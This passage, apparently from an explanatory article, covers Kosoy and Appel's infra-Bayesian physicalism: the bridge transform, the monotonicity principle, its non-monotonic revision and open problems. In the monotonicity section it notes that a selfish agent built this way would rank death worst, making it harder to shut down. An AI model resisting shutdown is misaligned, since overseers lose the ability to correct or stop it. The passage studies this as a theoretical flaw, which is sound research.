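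For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, they suggest completing each copy's history with its worst possible continuation, then counting only the copy with the lowest loss. In the ten-step example with the jamming output, a safe action gives 0.7 out of a possible 1, which is a loss of 0.3. A copy that takes the safe action at all ten steps loses 3. A copy that dies after four safe steps has lost 1.2, and the worst continuation adds 1 for each of the six remaining steps, for a total of 7.2. If both copies exist, the agent's loss is 3, so the second copy's death does not increase it.

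Death is therefore always as bad as the worst continuation. This avoids a problem with AIXI, where subtracting a constant from every reward could make death attractive. Here the subtraction changes every ten-step total by the same amount, including the total for a life cut short, which counts the rewards of its imagined continuation.

### The monotonicity problem

The rule about death follows from a more general restriction. Since the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, an agent that plans for the worst case has to assume that any harmful program may already be running. Suppose a designer wants a loss of 0.5 if nobody runs a certain program that simulates suffering, and 0.9 if somebody does. Even when nothing in the world depends on the program, the agent has to allow that it may be running, so the worst-case loss is 0.9. The loss is also 0.9 if the agent starts the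 program itself, so the agent has no reason to avoid starting it.

In effect, running more programs can never increase the loss. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. In an example from Kosoy, an agent can experience only a red room or a green room. Experiencing one room must be at least as good as experiencing neither, and experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing only one. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst outcome, and creating another, unconnected world never makes things worse, however much misery it contains. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and Kosoy and Appel note that this would make it harder to get the agent to shut down.

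Most people think that some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel take this objection seriously and offer four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, so their preferences need not obey the principle.
- The theory may be wrong.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over a terrible life may really be a belief about what follows death.
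- One could simply accept the principle.

They also argue that an AI system with such a loss would probably still do roughly what its users wanted. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and an even worse future, but something would already have gone badly wrong if these were the only options.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that the problem comes from worst-case reasoning and has little to do with physicalism. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. If the agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of this torture and none of the ice cream. If each further identical copy matters less than the one before, one more torture adds almost nothing, and the agent accepts the trade.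 Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Her theory makes that assumption because it has good mathematical consequences, which she suspects are important for learning, but she doesn't know whether the assumption is necessary.

### Later versions

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a *conservative* bridge transform. Roughly, this transform keeps only the largest open sets that pass, so a program counts as running only if something in the hypothesis requires it to be. In the second row of the lamp table, the transform keeps {0, 1}, so the program counts as not running. A designer can then give the suffering program a higher loss than its absence, and the agent will avoid starting it. The rock also no longer counts as possibly running AIXI, unless something about it depends on AIXI's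 output.

The drawback appears when the agent learns that the program's output is 0. It then moves from the second row to the third, where the conservative transform gives {0}. The program now counts as running, although nothing about the lamp has changed and the agent was previously confident that the program wasn't running. Under the original transform, the agent would only have moved from "perhaps" to "yes". Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

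Kosoy has proposed a hybrid in case humans turn out to be Cartesian agents. Each hypothesis would specify which part of the physical world records the user's actions and observations, and the AI system's loss could depend on that record without obeying the monotonicity principle. This brings back bridge rules, but for the user instead of the AI system. She has since renamed the whole theory "formal computational realism", to bring the name closer to the terms academic philosophers use.

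The theory has had some use in physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the bridge transform to work out which copies of an agent a quantum world runs when the copies have observed different results. In 2026, researchers also tested the worst-case rule, though not the bridge transform, by building a learning agent that uses infra-Bayesian updating. In a world with uncertainty of this kind, the agent's worst-case regret (its largest shortfall from the best available policy) was lower than that of standard learning algorithms.

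### What an engineer could prove

For Kosoy and Appel, refining a hypothesis means ruling out possibilities or describing the same world in more detail, for example in terms of atoms instead of objects. They prove that refining a hypothesis never adds possibilities to the result of the original bridge transform. So if a model of a chip's circuits implies that the chip runs a program, any model of its transistors that agrees with the circuit model implies it too. This is close to ordinary refinement and has the same limit, because a transistor model that includes stray particles may not agree with the circuit model.

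A second theorem connects the theory to Cartesian agents. It assumes that the world divides into an agent and an environment, and that nothing in the world simulates the agent on histories that don't occur. Under these assumptions, the world runs the agent's program on exactly the histories that do occur, and every policy has the same expected loss as in the Cartesian setting. An engineer who could establish that the boundary exists could therefore keep using the Cartesian definition. The theorem doesn't cover a world where the boundary is faulty, as it is when the machine is damaged.

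Kosoy and Appel score a program by how rarely a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 does, the program scores 10 bits. They expect programs with arbitrarily high scores to exist, but they haven't proved it. The theory doesn't provide a new ideal policy for a program to match, and they see no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI.

The 2021 theorems cover only finite sets of programs and physical states, and the theory still lacks a guarantee that a physicalist agent will learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of such a guarantee the biggest gap, and adds that such guarantees will need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. If an intruder rewrites the history on the disk, the agent's memory may no longer be real in Kosoy and Appel's sense, in which case their definition places no condition on what the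 program does next.

Applying the bridge transform directly to a real program also looks infeasible. Ten programs with yes-or-no outputs give 1,024 computational universes and about 10³⁰⁸ possible open sets, and an agent's program needs at least one output for every history it might face. An engineer would need a way to establish how a chip depends on its program without listing the possibilities, much as a refinement mapping avoids checking every run.
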